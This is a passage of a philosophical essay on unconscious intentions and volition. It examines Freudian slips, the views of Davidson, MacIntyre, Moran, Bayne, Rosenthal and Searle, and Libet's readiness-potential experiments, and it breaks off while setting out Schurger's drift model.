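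In *Freudian slips revisited*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) says the remaining disagreement is about what causes a slip. Freud thought it was an unconscious urge, while many psychologists now think it is just habit. For example, a president who has opened and closed hundreds of sessions has often said two sentences that begin in much the same way, and if he is thinking about something else he may finish the wrong one.

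Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, included an *Examination Of The Psychoanalytic Theory Of Slips* in his book on the foundations of psychoanalysis. His general objection is that Freud's clinical evidence doesn't establish causes. Free association may well show that the young man was worried about a pregnancy. But a serious worry is likely to come up wherever one starts, so this doesn't show that the worry made him forget a Latin word. The analyst may also unintentionally steer the conversation by showing more interest in some answers than others. Even a large collection of striking cases can't show whether such worries cause slips. For that, one would have to compare how often people with and without such a worry make slips of the relevant kind.

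### Making sense of an action and causing it

Grünbaum's objection to Freud applies a point that Donald Davidson made about reasons in general. In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson said that a reason consists of a desire and a belief. For example, a woman goes to the window because she wants some air and believes that opening it will let some in. Her desire and belief explain what she did by showing what seemed good about it to her.

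But that can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a man has two reasons for visiting his aunt: he enjoys her company, and he hopes to inherit her house. Either would make sense of the visit, but he may be going for only one of them. Davidson argues that the reason for which he goes is the one that causes him to go. An explanation by reasons must therefore both make sense of the action and identify what caused it.

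Before Davidson, many philosophers thought that treating an unconscious motive as both a purpose and a cause ran together two kinds of explanation. MacIntyre (1958), in *The Unconscious*, complains that Freud uses "unconscious motive" for both the purpose of an act and the force driving it, and calls this "simply a confusion". In his view, Freud's real achievement was to redescribe neurotic behaviour, finding purposes where others saw only symptoms. He thinks causes explain why the patient can't recognise her purpose. If Davidson is right, there is no confusion, because every reason someone acts on is both a purpose and a cause. But Freud then has to show that the purpose he found caused the patient's behaviour as well as making sense of it.

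MacIntyre's own example shows why the difference matters. A nineteen-year-old patient of Freud's couldn't go to bed until she had removed every clock and jug that might make a noise and inspected the room. After putting out the light, she would turn it on and inspect again. Most people would say that the ritual stopped her from sleeping, but MacIntyre reports Freud as saying that she performed it in order *not* to sleep. In his lecture, though, Freud gives more attention to another purpose. The ritual also required that the bolster never touch the back of the bed, and the patient told him that the bolster had always seemed to her a woman and the bedstead a man. Freud concluded that she was keeping her parents apart. Either purpose would make some sense of the ritual, so fitting the facts doesn't settle which of them, if either, motivated her.

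MacIntyre is more doubtful still about "the unconscious" as a noun. He doesn't object to saying that someone acts unconsciously or has an unconscious purpose. But Freud also speaks of the unconscious as a thing that explains how childhood events affect adult life. Science often appeals to things nobody can observe, and can be right to. Physicists believe in electrons because electron theory predicts many results they couldn't otherwise have predicted. They gave up the ether because it predicted nothing beyond what they had introduced it to explain. MacIntyre can find no consequence of the unconscious existing that doesn't follow equally from Freud's claims about childhood and adult behaviour, and he fears that the unconscious is more like the ether.

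He withdrew part of this in the preface to the 2004 edition. He had objected that nobody could observe repression, and he now thought that positivist ideas about what counts as observable had influenced him too much. But someone who rejects positivism can still want an explanation to have some consequences besides the facts it was designed to fit. It is reasonable to ask the same of a single unconscious intention. If the only evidence that the President intended to close the session is that he said "closed", then we learn nothing more about the slip by attributing that intention to him.

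Even if the President's wish did cause his slip, Davidson himself gave a reason to doubt that he intended to say "closed." Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief make sense of letting go, and they cause it, but he didn't let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. Boudreaux's slips are similar, because a wish causes them and they match the wish, but the person never uses them to get what he wants.

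A wish to be innocent makes sense of the patient's hand-washing only if she believed that soap removes guilt, and she would presumably have laughed at that suggestion. Freud could say that she believed it unconsciously, but then he has added a second hidden state to support the first. Or he could say that washing gave her some of the relief she would have felt at being forgiven, and that this relief kept her washing. This seems more likely, but it explains the washing by what it does for her, as one might explain nail-biting, without supposing that she chose it as a way of becoming innocent.

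### Hearing about it from a therapist

Freud accepted a patient's word when the patient agreed with his interpretation, but was prepared to keep the interpretation when the patient disagreed. He compared himself to a judge, who believes an accused man's confession but not his denial. This sounds like a way of never being wrong, but MacIntyre defends it up to a point, because people treat one another's motives in the same way. If Smith behaves ambitiously and admits that he is ambitious, the matter is settled. If he denies it, he has to offer another plausible account of his behaviour, or his friends will go on thinking him ambitious.

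According to MacIntyre, to intend something is to show a certain pattern in one's behaviour and to be such that one *would* acknowledge the aim under the right conditions. For most intentions, someone only has to ask, but a neurotic patient may need years of analysis. If the patient would not accept an interpretation under any conditions, it is mistaken. On this view, unlike Siegler's, an intention can be unconscious for a long time, but it can't be one that the person could never acknowledge.

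It is hard to say which conditions are the right ones. MacIntyre himself imagines a suggestible patient who knows some psychoanalytic theory and gradually comes to "remember" a suitable childhood. He also notes that therapists with incompatible theories report about the same rate of cures, so a patient's recovery doesn't show that the interpretation was correct. People sincerely give false reasons for what they do even when no therapist is involved. If a therapist can get a patient to acknowledge almost any motive given enough time, the acknowledgement is poor evidence that the patient had that motive.

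Richard Moran, in his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*, shows that a patient can also acknowledge a motive in two different ways. Suppose a therapist persuades Tom that he is trying to get himself dismissed from his job. Tom has insulted two managers, missed the one deadline that mattered, and felt oddly cheerful each time. He concludes from this record, "I must be trying to get sacked," much as Marta accepted what her friend's map showed. Moran calls this attributing an attitude to oneself, and contrasts it with avowing the attitude.

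People normally know what they intend by deciding what to do, not by looking at what they have done. When Tom is asked whether he will apply for a job in Leeds, he thinks about the job, the rent and his children's school, and answers by making up his mind. When he says "I'm going to apply", he is committing himself rather than predicting his own behaviour, and he can be asked to defend the decision. For Moran, the problem with having only a therapist's word for an attitude is that the patient can't commit himself to it in this way. His view of whether the attitude is justified makes no difference to whether he has it.

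An unconscious intention would explain Tom's behaviour differently from a conscious one. If he had consciously decided to get himself dismissed and then learned that he would lose his pension, he could change his mind, and the insults would probably stop. If the aim is unconscious, he can decide that he badly needs the job and still insult a third manager the following week. The difference is large, but it is one of degree, because reflection doesn't always change conscious intentions either, as many people find when they try to stop smoking. The therapist may have found the right explanation, but Tom doesn't yet see the aim as his reason for insulting his managers.

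Moran's distinction also casts doubt on using acknowledgement as proof of an earlier intention. If Tom says after another year, "Yes, I want to get out of that place, and I'm going to," he is avowing an intention. But he does so by making up his mind today, which doesn't show what moved him when he missed the deadline. His earlier remark about the record did concern the past, but it was an inference from behaviour that his therapist could have made without him. An avowal can therefore end the estrangement that Moran describes without showing whether the therapist was right all along.

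### What would show that it is an intention?

If neither a good fit nor the patient's agreement is enough, the remaining evidence is what the person does when circumstances change. Bratman's account of what intentions do suggests that someone who intends an end will look for new means when the old ones fail, stop when she has achieved it, take account of what she learns, and fit it with her other plans.

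Each of these features helps to distinguish an intention from other causes of behaviour. A reflex doesn't search for new means, and a habit continues whether or not it still serves a purpose. A bare cause, such as a fever that makes someone restless, produces behaviour with no end to achieve. Fitting an aim into other plans is the hardest feature to imitate. A thermostat turns the heating off when the room is warm and on again when someone opens a window, but it has no other plans to change for the sake of keeping the house at 20 degrees.

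The woman who washes her hands has found a new means of keeping them clean, which is to use her elbow on door handles. Very likely she would also find another tap if one were broken, and leave home early to allow time for washing. But all of this serves an end she would happily admit to, having clean hands, so it shows nothing about guilt. To show that she treats clean hands as a *means* to a clear conscience, one would need a case where the two aims lead to different behaviour. If her husband learned of the affair and forgave her, a woman who was washing away guilt should wash less, while a woman who was afraid of dirt should carry on as before. Given a chance to confess or make amends, the woman washing away guilt might take it instead of washing.

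Whether she stops is harder to interpret. People who wash compulsively often go on long after their hands are clean, which suggests that they aren't washing only to get clean. Freud could say that she continues because water never removes the guilt. But someone with an intention usually gives up a method that keeps failing, and she doesn't. Her washing may have begun with guilt but become more like a habit, or a way of calming herself, that now aims only at a few minutes of relief.

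Freud's patient with the bolster is a stronger case, because wanting quiet and wanting to keep her parents apart would lead her to act differently. If she had wanted only quiet, she would have shut the door between her room and her parents'. Instead she insisted on keeping it open, which let in noise but also let her listen to them. Years earlier she had pretended to be frightened so that the door would stay open, and had sometimes got into bed between them. When she grew too big for that, she persuaded her mother to change places with her. She used different means to the same end, depending on what she could get away with at the time, which also makes it less likely that she simply wanted to stay awake. But much of this was conscious, since she knew that she was pretending to be afraid. The best evidence that she wanted to keep her parents apart comes from the time when she was consciously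 trying to do so. It can't show that she still intended this, unconsciously, when she arranged her pillows, or that the pillows were more than a ritual left over from an aim she once had.

The President's case offers almost nothing to test, because the slip lasted only a second. When the laughter made him realize what he had said, he corrected it, so he used the new information to serve his declared aim and not the supposed hidden one. He didn't try another way of ending the session, such as finding a fault in the agenda or falling ill. A slip like this might come from a wish, but nothing in it resembles pursuing a goal.

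Freud saw that a single slip was weak evidence of an unconscious intention, and he thought repeated slips were better evidence. If a person makes several different kinds of mistake with the same result, he said, this "fits well with the idea of design". His example is Ernest Jones, a fellow psychoanalyst, who left a letter on his desk for several days. When Jones finally posted it, it came back because he hadn't addressed it. He addressed it and took it to the post without a stamp. He then admitted to himself that he didn't want to send it.

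Jones's case is much more like an intention than the President's slip is. When one obstacle was gone, another took its place, and the letter still didn't arrive. But Jones might just have been careless, since careless people also leave letters lying about and forget addresses and stamps. Or he might have disliked the task and done it badly without aiming to make it fail. It would help to know whether the other letters he posted that week had stamps.

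## Can an act be willed without being consciously willed?

When Ernest Jones posted his letter without a stamp, he knew that he was posting a letter. If he unconsciously intended the letter never to arrive, that intention lasted for days and led to several separate mistakes. So someone could accept everything Freud says about Jones and still hold that Jones consciously willed each thing he did when he did it.

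Bayne defends a view of this kind. He largely accepts that standing intentions can be unconscious, but denies that the volitions that start and guide actions can be. On his view, a volition exists only while it is affecting what someone thinks or does. Bayne compares this to the difference between believing and judging. Someone may believe for forty years that whales are mammals, but she judges that they are only when something makes her think about it. He also mentions an argument that standing states never become conscious themselves, and only give rise to events that do.

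A volition can also fail. William James described a man who tries to raise his arm and thinks he has raised it, unaware that something is holding it down. On Bayne's account, this man has a volition but does not raise his arm.

One could settle by definition whether volitions must be conscious. The psychologist Daniel Wegner takes the will to be a person's conscious feeling of causing what she does, so even an action that looks voluntary is not willed if she lacks that feeling. This definition makes unconscious willing a contradiction, but anyone who believes in it can call it something else. Bayne makes the more substantial claim that whatever starts and guides a movement must be conscious if the movement is to be the person's own doing.

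### Signalling without thinking

Suppose a woman is driving home and arguing with her daughter about a school trip. As she nears her street, she signals and slows down. She doesn't think about signalling, and she has nothing to decide, because she turns there every evening. But she signals intentionally, and if her daughter asked why, she would say "because we're turning". Something made her signal at this junction and not at the one before.

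Alfred Mele would say that she had a proximal intention to signal but may not have been conscious of it, since he treats having an intention and being conscious of it as separate matters. One of his own examples is unlocking his office door in the morning. He intends to unlock it, but he has no doubt about what to do when he gets there, so he acquires the intention without making a decision. If he searched his memory for a decision, he would find none because he never made one.

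According to the reviewer of Mele's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mele knows of no good argument that proximal intentions must be conscious. Few of the functions philosophers use to define intentions mention consciousness. The reviewer also finds Mele cautious about whether unconscious proximal intentions exist. Mele tends to argue that *if* some unconscious state functions as a proximal intention, then psychologists have misread certain experiments. He doesn't rely on Freud, and his account doesn't require an unconscious agency working against the conscious one.

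Other philosophers doubt that routine acts involve proximal intentions. Ann Bumpus ties intentions to planning and reasoning about means, and concludes that people do many things intentionally without any relevant intention. *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed* argues that intentions do more than trigger actions, and that other states can trigger at least some intentional actions. If so, the driver may have had no proximal intention, conscious or unconscious.

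Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, tested whether ordinary speakers share these doubts. They gave 197 American adults short stories about acts that need little or no thought, and asked them to rate their agreement with statements about each story from 1 to 7. In one story, Al arrives at work, turns on his computer and starts checking his email, and the computer crashes. The average rating was 6.45 for the statement that Al intended to turn the computer on and 6.61 for the statement that he did so intentionally. The same two statements about making it crash averaged 1.40 and 1.45. In another story, Beth slams on her brakes because a dog runs out, and the averages for her braking were 5.94 and 6.32. So most people readily attribute intentions in routine and hurried acts. But participants weren't told whether Al or Beth was aware of intending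 anything, and may have assumed that they were, so the results don't show that people believe in *unconscious* proximal intentions.

The survey also can't show what started Al's movement. But even if Bumpus is right that we shouldn't call it an intention, something made the driver's hand move at the right junction, and we can still ask whether that had to be conscious.

Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, describes a view shared by many philosophers, that an agent need not be aware of her intention as she acts, provided that she could become aware of it. He borrows Davidson's example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. The cook may do this out of habit while thinking about something else, but the act still seems intentional because she could say what she was doing and why. The same is true of the driver, and of Marta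 in the case where she is thinking about dinner but would answer if asked.

### Rosenthal's separate awareness

Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, reaches a stronger conclusion from a theory of what makes any mental state conscious. He argues from intuition that a state is conscious only when the person is aware of being in it. He explains this awareness as a second state, a thought that she is in the first. This thought is usually unconscious itself, because it would take a further thought about it to make it conscious.

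The awareness must also seem direct, so on Rosenthal's account, too, the map of Marta's walks would not make her aim conscious.

If a volition and the awareness of it are two states, the volition can occur without the awareness. Rosenthal adds that an act is intentional when a volition to perform it causes it. When Marta turns left at the chemist's, her volition produces a left turn because its content is to turn left. It has that content whether or not she is aware of the volition. So an unconscious volition can cause an act and make it intentional in the same way a conscious one does.

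Rosenthal also thinks that people do a lot of reasoning unconsciously. Solutions to problems often "just come to us", and he thinks the best explanation is that we have been working on them without knowing it. He cites experiments by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which people made better simple consumer choices after deliberating consciously, but better complex ones without conscious deliberation. Rosenthal reads brain recordings from before a movement as further support, which Bayne disputes. Even if the shopping results are correct, they concern how people prepare for a choice. A shopper may weigh up sofas unconsciously while doing a crossword and still choose one consciously.

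Bayne replies that we can easily read too much into the remark that we are conscious of our conscious states. Someone who smiles a smile doesn't do two things, and perhaps someone who is conscious of a pain isn't in two states. In *Conscious Intentions*, Dardis (2011) explains the ambiguity with a distinction from Bayne's earlier work. "I am conscious of seeing the apple" may report a second state that is about the seeing, or it may mean only that the seeing is itself conscious. Rosenthal needs the first reading, but ordinary language doesn't favour it over the second.

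Rosenthal faces a further difficulty even if he is right that the awareness is a separate state. The state that moves Marta's feet might be able to occur without her being aware of it, yet count as a *volition* only when she is. In the same way, a husband could have existed without his wife, but he could not have been a husband without a wife. Rosenthal would answer that a volition only needs to start an act because of its content. Bayne thinks a rare neurological disorder shows that this isn't enough.

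### The anarchic hand

Damage to the frontal lobes, or to the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, occasionally leaves a person with a hand that acts against her wishes. It may grasp a door knob as she walks past, lift a cup of tea she knows is too hot to drink, or seize the steering wheel while she is driving. Patients complain that the hand "has a mind of its own", and hold it down with the other one.

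The hand's movements have goals, so something in the patient must represent those goals and guide the movements towards them. She seems to learn what her hand is doing by watching it, as she would with another person's hand. This looks like the kind of state Rosenthal describes, an unconscious one that starts and guides an act because of its content.

Bayne agrees that the state is unconscious but denies that it is a volition. A nearby cup or door knob triggers the anarchic hand's movement, regardless of what the patient knows or intends. He contrasts this with someone who has sworn off sugar and "finds himself" reaching for a doughnut at an office party. That person can stop himself if he learns that the doughnut is poisoned, that he will get a million dollars for resisting, or that better doughnuts are on their way. As far as Bayne knows, none of this would affect an anarchic hand, and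 the patient would have to sit on it to stop it.

So a volition must do more than start and guide a movement. It must also be connected to the rest of what the person believes and intends. Bayne turns this into an argument against unconscious volitions:

1. Volition is a personal-level phenomenon. When someone wills a movement, she is guiding it, and not merely some process inside her.
2. Personal-level phenomena must be able to contribute to central coordinating agency, which is roughly a person's ability to bring together what she believes, wants and intends, and to act in the light of all of it.
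3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.

It follows that there can be no unconscious volitions. Bayne regards the first premise as self-evident. The second draws on Ian Phillips's proposal for distinguishing what belongs to the person from what belongs to her parts. Bayne can't use the usual alternative, that personal-level states are the ones that can be conscious, because it would assume his conclusion.

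The second and third premises together seem to rule out too much. Standing intentions also belong to the person, so by the second premise they must be able to contribute to central coordinating agency. If only conscious representations can contribute, there are no unconscious standing intentions either, which Bayne doesn't want to say. He could answer that a standing intention contributes indirectly, by giving rise to something conscious when the person needs it. But Mele can say the same about the driver's intention to signal. If her daughter asks what she is doing, or a cyclist appears on her left, the intention will become conscious and she can reconsider it.

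Bayne does say that a representation must be able to contribute *directly*, and he could add that a volition is never dormant. The driver's intention is already moving her hand. But an active state may still need to become conscious before she can reason with it. To exclude the driver's intention, Bayne has to show that a state she can reason with only once it becomes conscious is not yet hers. The anarchic hand doesn't show that, because its movements seem to be cut off from the patient's reasoning altogether.

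### Pacing the room

People pace while lost in thought, doodle in meetings and tap their fingers on desks. If they do these things without any awareness of doing them, that is a problem for Bayne's view. He rejects the reply that pacing, like the movements of an anarchic hand, doesn't belong to the person, because pacing depends on what the pacer knows. No object in the room draws her back and forth, and she would stop at once if she saw a venomous snake in the corner.

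He therefore denies that it is unconscious. People can be conscious of things they aren't attending to, and he thinks a pacer has a faint background awareness of her pacing while she thinks about something else. He says the same about cases like the driver's, since someone who picks up a glass usually attends to the glass and not to picking it up.

Skilled performers raise a similar problem, because people sometimes say that experts act best when they are not aware of what they are doing. Bayne answers that experts, unlike anarchic hand patients, know what they are doing without having to attend to it. He thinks practice changes what they are aware of. For example, a beginner at the piano may have to will each note, while a concert pianist wills a whole phrase, and subpersonal processes in her brain cause the individual finger movements. On Bayne's account, the expert's volitions are as conscious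 as the beginner's, but each covers more of the action.

This is a sensible description of learning the piano, but it gives Bayne two ways of dealing with almost any example. If the driver seems unaware of flicking the indicator, he can say she was aware of it at the edge of her consciousness. Or he can say it was only part of a larger act that she consciously willed, turning into her street. It would help to have a rule, set in advance, for deciding which reply applies without looking at which acts people are aware of.

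Testing for the faint awareness is also hard. If someone asks the pacer whether she knew she was pacing, she may say "No, I hadn't noticed." Bayne can reply that noticing requires attention, which he never claimed she was giving. If she says "Yes, I suppose so", Mele can reply that the question made her aware of it. Asking her later is no better, because Bayne allows that such awareness may leave little trace in memory, as with David Armstrong's long-distance driver, who suddenly "comes to" and can't recall the last stretch of road.

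Even if the pacer is faintly aware of pacing, it doesn't follow that her *volition* is conscious. She might be aware only of her legs moving and the room going by. Dardis argues that sensing one's own movement differs from consciously intending it, because a perception is accurate when it matches what is happening, whereas an intention succeeds when it makes something happen. He argues against the philosopher Jesse Prinz that intentions can themselves be conscious as we act. But he also says that in much ordinary, unreflective action a person may be conscious of what she is doing without having a conscious intention to do it. If he is right about that, the pacer has the background awareness Bayne describes, but it doesn't show that her volition is conscious.

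The snake example shows that what the pacer sees can affect her pacing, but Bayne's second premise requires that her volition to pace can contribute to her reasoning about other things. Her volition might respond to everything she consciously sees and believes, and so pass the test that the anarchic hand fails, even if she could not reason with it. To stop pacing, she needs to be conscious of the snake, but it is less clear that she needs to be conscious of her volition to pace.

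### Does coordination require consciousness?

Some theories of consciousness make the third premise true by definition. If "conscious" means "available for reasoning and the control of action", then only conscious states can contribute to coordinating what a person does. But the premise then implies nothing about experience. Bayne means phenomenal consciousness, so he has to argue that only phenomenally conscious states can contribute.

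Bayne starts from perception. Information someone perceives unconsciously can speed up or slow down her thinking, but it seems she can't weigh it against her other beliefs and plans until it becomes conscious. He thinks the same is likely true of volitions.

An experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby, which Rosenthal discusses, illustrates the claim about perception. Participants see a word such as "reason", then the letters "rea", which they have to complete to make any word *except* the one they have just seen. They mostly avoid the word when they see it clearly, but tend to write it when it appears too briefly for them to notice. In the second case, the word has influenced them, but they can't use it to follow the instruction.

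Rosenthal points out that this does not test whether volitions must be conscious. The participants believed they had seen no word, so they thought they were following the instruction when they wrote "reason". They may have been fully conscious of willing what they wrote, even though they were not conscious of having seen a word. To apply the result to volitions, Bayne has to assume that intending and perceiving work the same way.

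It is also uncertain whether consciousness makes the difference in perception. Lau (2009), in *Volition and the Function of Consciousness*, suggests that the stimuli people perceive consciously usually produce stronger signals in the brain. Perhaps the stronger signal lets people use the information, and conscious experience merely tends to accompany the signal. Testing this would require a stimulus that produced a strong signal without conscious experience. Rosenthal makes a similar point about willing. Some behaviour may well be possible only when people's volitions are conscious, but whatever makes the behaviour possible may also make the volition conscious.

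Bayne's other evidence comes from slips. He describes a father, Pete, who usually leaves his small son at kindergarten on the way to work. One hot day the kindergarten is closed, so Pete has to take the boy with him. Preoccupied, he parks and walks to his office, leaving his son asleep in the car, and the boy dies. Pete was aware of parking and walking away, and he still intended to look after his son, but the intention didn't come to mind when he needed it. Bayne says that if it had, Pete would surely have gone back, which suggests that consciousness is what makes an intention available. But the intention seems to have had no effect at all, conscious or unconscious, so the case shows that Pete needed an active reminder without showing that the reminder had to be conscious.

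If these doubts are all unfounded, and only conscious states contribute to central coordinating agency in humans, that would be an important discovery about human minds. But it wouldn't by itself establish Bayne's conclusion that unconscious volitions are not *possible*. In setting up the problem, Bayne says that even if the nature of volition allows both conscious and unconscious volitions, some minds might be designed so that their volitions must be conscious. Human minds might be designed that way.

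To get the stronger conclusion, Bayne would have to consider agents very unlike us. An alien might make long-term plans, learn from its mistakes and abandon projects that it learns will harm its young, without having conscious experience. If such an alien is possible, an agent can coordinate its beliefs and goals without experience, and the third premise is not true of every agent. Bayne could reply that the alien is impossible or only appears to coordinate anything, but the evidence from perception and slips supports neither reply. His argument is more persuasive as a hypothesis about humans.

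He does answer the objection that if beliefs, desires and emotions can be unconscious, it would be odd if volitions couldn't be. He says that beliefs and desires can be standing states, so it may be better to compare volitions with other mental events, such as judgements, pains and perceptions. Someone who doubts that there are unconscious pains might reasonably doubt that there are unconscious volitions. But this won't persuade Rosenthal, who thinks experiments have shown that perception can be unconscious.

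### Searle's connection principle

John Searle (1990) proposes a weaker link between mind and consciousness in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*. His connection principle holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. This allows for the driver's intention to signal, since she could become conscious of it at any moment. It also seems to allow for Marta's aim, even if she would need years of therapy to recognise it. Searle means the principle to exclude the rules and calculations that cognitive scientists attribute to people who could never become aware of them, such as rules of grammar that no ordinary speaker can state.

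Searle's argument depends on the fact that we always think of things in one way and not another. Suppose Ines lives in the oldest house in her street. Marta can intend to walk past Ines's house without intending to walk past the oldest house in the street, even though they are the same house. Searle thinks that consciousness gives a thought its particular way of representing things, and that an unconscious state represents things in a particular way only because it could be conscious.

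What Marta would do in different circumstances can also favour one description of her aim over the other, without any appeal to consciousness. If Ines moved to a modern flat across town, Marta would presumably change her walks if she had been trying to see Ines, and keep them the same if she loved old buildings. It is less clear whether this method could always give a single answer.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that Searle never explains why being about something should depend on consciousness. As they read him, his argument is just that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish states that are really about something from states that we only describe that way. They also think that nobody has stated the principle in a form that is both plausible and controversial. If it means only that we can conceive of an unconscious state being conscious,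 cognitive scientists can agree. They ask us to imagine a pill that makes people conscious of all the mental processes involved in using language. Linguists who believe in unconscious rules can accept that such a pill is possible, because it wouldn't show that they had been wrong.

Searle's principle is controversial only if it means that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt this, because becoming conscious usually changes what a state does, and what a state does helps to determine what kind of state it is. Their example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. On one psychological theory, the brain's record of the word is active, but not active enough for the person to say it. When it becomes active enough, she remembers the word, and the record starts to affect her speech and thought in different ways. The half-remembering may then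 have ended and a different event begun, in which case the half-remembering could never have been conscious.

Something similar might happen to Marta if she became aware of her aim, since she could then reconsider it. We could describe this either as her old intention becoming conscious or as a new, conscious intention replacing whatever had been sending her past the house. If the second description is right, Searle can't use the new intention to show that the earlier state was an intention.

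Searle's account of unconscious states raises a different problem. According to Smith's *John Searle* (1999), Searle holds that unconscious states are mental only because they have the power to cause conscious ones. González Castán, in *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality* (1999), argues that Searle gives no coherent account of unconscious mental states. In Marta's case, for example, a power to produce a conscious intention tomorrow doesn't explain how she finds her way round the roadworks today. Searle can say that the brain process with this power also guides her movements. But then the brain process fully explains what she does, and it is unclear what we add by calling it an unconscious intention.

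### Possible counterexamples

A counterexample to Searle would be a state that represents something in one particular way, explains what a person does, and could never become conscious. Linguists may think that their rules of grammar meet this description. Searle denies that such rules are mental, so linguists would have to persuade him that speakers follow the rules, and that the rules don't merely describe what speakers' brains do.

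Mele and Rosenthal claim only that unconscious willing can occur, so no number of consciously willed acts could refute them. Mele would have to change his mind if someone found a function that every proximal intention must perform and no unconscious state could. An experiment could provide some evidence about humans. If researchers removed a person's awareness of an intention while leaving the underlying brain signal just as strong, and she could no longer adjust her action to what she knew, that would suggest the awareness had helped her do so. Rosenthal would be harder to persuade, because he thinks the possibility of unconscious volitions follows from what consciousness is. An opponent would need to show that a state can be conscious when the person is in no way aware of it, or that a state can start an act because of the state's content and still not be a volition.

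For Bayne, the counterexample would be an act that fits with everything the person knows and intends but that she has no experience of willing. Pacing could be an example, if we could rule out faint awareness. An anarchic hand might be a clearer one. Suppose a patient's hand keeps reaching for a doughnut, but she insists she isn't moving it and has to watch it to find out what it is doing. Then someone tells her the doughnut is poisoned, and the hand stops, though she makes no effort to restrain it. When she learns that this was a joke, it starts reaching again. By Bayne's standards the movement would now belong to her, and her reports would suggest that she was not conscious of willing it. He expects that no such warning would work, but he cites nobody who has tried one. If it did work, he could still say she was faintly aware of moving her hand, but then he would have to explain why he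 believes other patients who say they are not moving theirs.

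## Do intentions form in the brain before people are aware of them?

Researchers have spent decades recording brain activity in people who have normal control of their hands. On average, the activity begins before people say they were aware of wanting to move. Many writers have concluded that the brain forms an intention a moment before the person becomes aware of it. If they are right, everyone has unconscious intentions throughout the day, though each lasts less than a second. These would be proximal intentions, which are intentions to move now, and very different from whatever makes Marta go past Ines's house. Still, one clear case would be enough to show that an intention need not be conscious, and Rosenthal and Bayne disagree about whether this research provides one.

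### Libet's clock

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet designed the best-known experiment. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports results from five students. Each student looked at the centre of a small screen, where a spot of light travelled round a dial like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. The student let the spot go round once, then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it. Libet encouraged the students not to plan the movement but to let the urge come by itself. A few seconds after moving, the student reported where the spot had been when he or she first became aware of wanting to move, and this reported time is called W time.

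Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and an electrode on the scalp recorded electrical activity from the brain. The voltage change before a single movement is too small to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so the researchers recorded 40 movements, lined up the recordings at the moment the muscle became active, and averaged them. Averaging tends to cancel out activity unrelated to the movement, leaving the readiness potential, a slow shift towards negative voltage that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described in 1965.

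When the students said they hadn't planned any of the 40 movements, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. (Libet usually gave the figure as about 550.) The average W time across all the sessions was 204 milliseconds before muscle activity, so for the unplanned movements the brain activity began about a third of a second before the reported awareness. When the students had planned some of the movements, the readiness potential began about a second before muscle activity.

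Libet also checked how well the students could use the clock. He gave them faint pulses on the back of the hand at random moments, and on average they reported these 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this would put W time at about 150 milliseconds before the movement and make the gap slightly larger. In separate trials, the students reported moving 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active.

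Later experiments have mostly found the same order of events. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) discusses a statistical summary of almost 40 of them, in which the readiness potential began 479 milliseconds before the reported intention. That figure comes from only six of the studies, and their results varied a good deal, but there is little reason to doubt that the readiness potential usually begins first.

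### What begins half a second before?

Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. But they measured a voltage and collected reports, and an unconscious intention has to be inferred from these. The early activity may be an intention that the student isn't yet aware of, or it may be an urge or some kind of preparation that leads to an intention only later. Or perhaps nothing in particular begins half a second before the movement, and the slow rise in voltage comes from the way researchers average their recordings.

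Mele argues that the early brain activity reflects an urge or preparation to move, rather than an intention. People often want to do something without having settled on it, and so without intending it. Libet's students sometimes felt an urge to move, suppressed it and waited for another. Libet thought people could consciously "veto" a movement in the last fifth of a second or so before it. But if the students could still let the urge pass, they may not yet have intended to move. Libet also didn't separate urges from intentions in his instructions. He described what the students should look out for as an urge, an intention or a decision, and they mostly preferred to call it "wanting" or an "urge".

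Averaging the recordings makes it harder to tell which of these the readiness potential reflects. The researchers lined up the recordings by muscle activity, so every recording in the average ended in a movement. If the voltage also rose at other times and then fell without any movement, the average would not show it. We would want to know how often the early activity occurs without a movement following it before concluding that it is an intention.

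A readiness potential can also precede movements that nobody seems to have intended. Keller and Heckhausen asked eight people to count down from 3,521 in threes and watched for small movements of their hands and fingers. Triggiani and colleagues report that a readiness potential, though a smaller one, came before movements the people didn't know they had made. The people may just have been fidgeting, in which case the readiness potential doesn't prove that they intended to move, consciously or unconsciously. Someone who already believes in unconscious intentions could still attribute these movements to them.

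Soon and colleagues scanned people's brains while a stream of letters went by, and asked them to move their right or left hand and to say which letter was showing when they chose. Activity in two parts of the brain predicted which hand they would choose about seven seconds in advance, but only slightly better than chance. If people had already settled on a hand by then, we would expect the prediction to be far more accurate. A slight leaning towards one hand, which they could easily have overcome, would explain the result just as well.

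### A slow rise without a decision

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a model in which the readiness potential doesn't begin with any event. The model treats the activity that leads to a movement as a level, *u*, which drifts up and down. When it reaches a fixed threshold, the person moves. In each small step of time, *dt*, the level changes by

*du = (I − ku) dt + cξ√dt*

Here *I* is a weak, constant input that represents the student's general readiness to move at some point, as the experiment requires. The term *ku* is a leak, which drains the level faster the higher it gets, as water runs faster out of a hole in a fuller bucket. The noise, *ξ*, is a random number that changes at every step and is as likely to be negative as positive, and *c* determines how strongly it affects the level.

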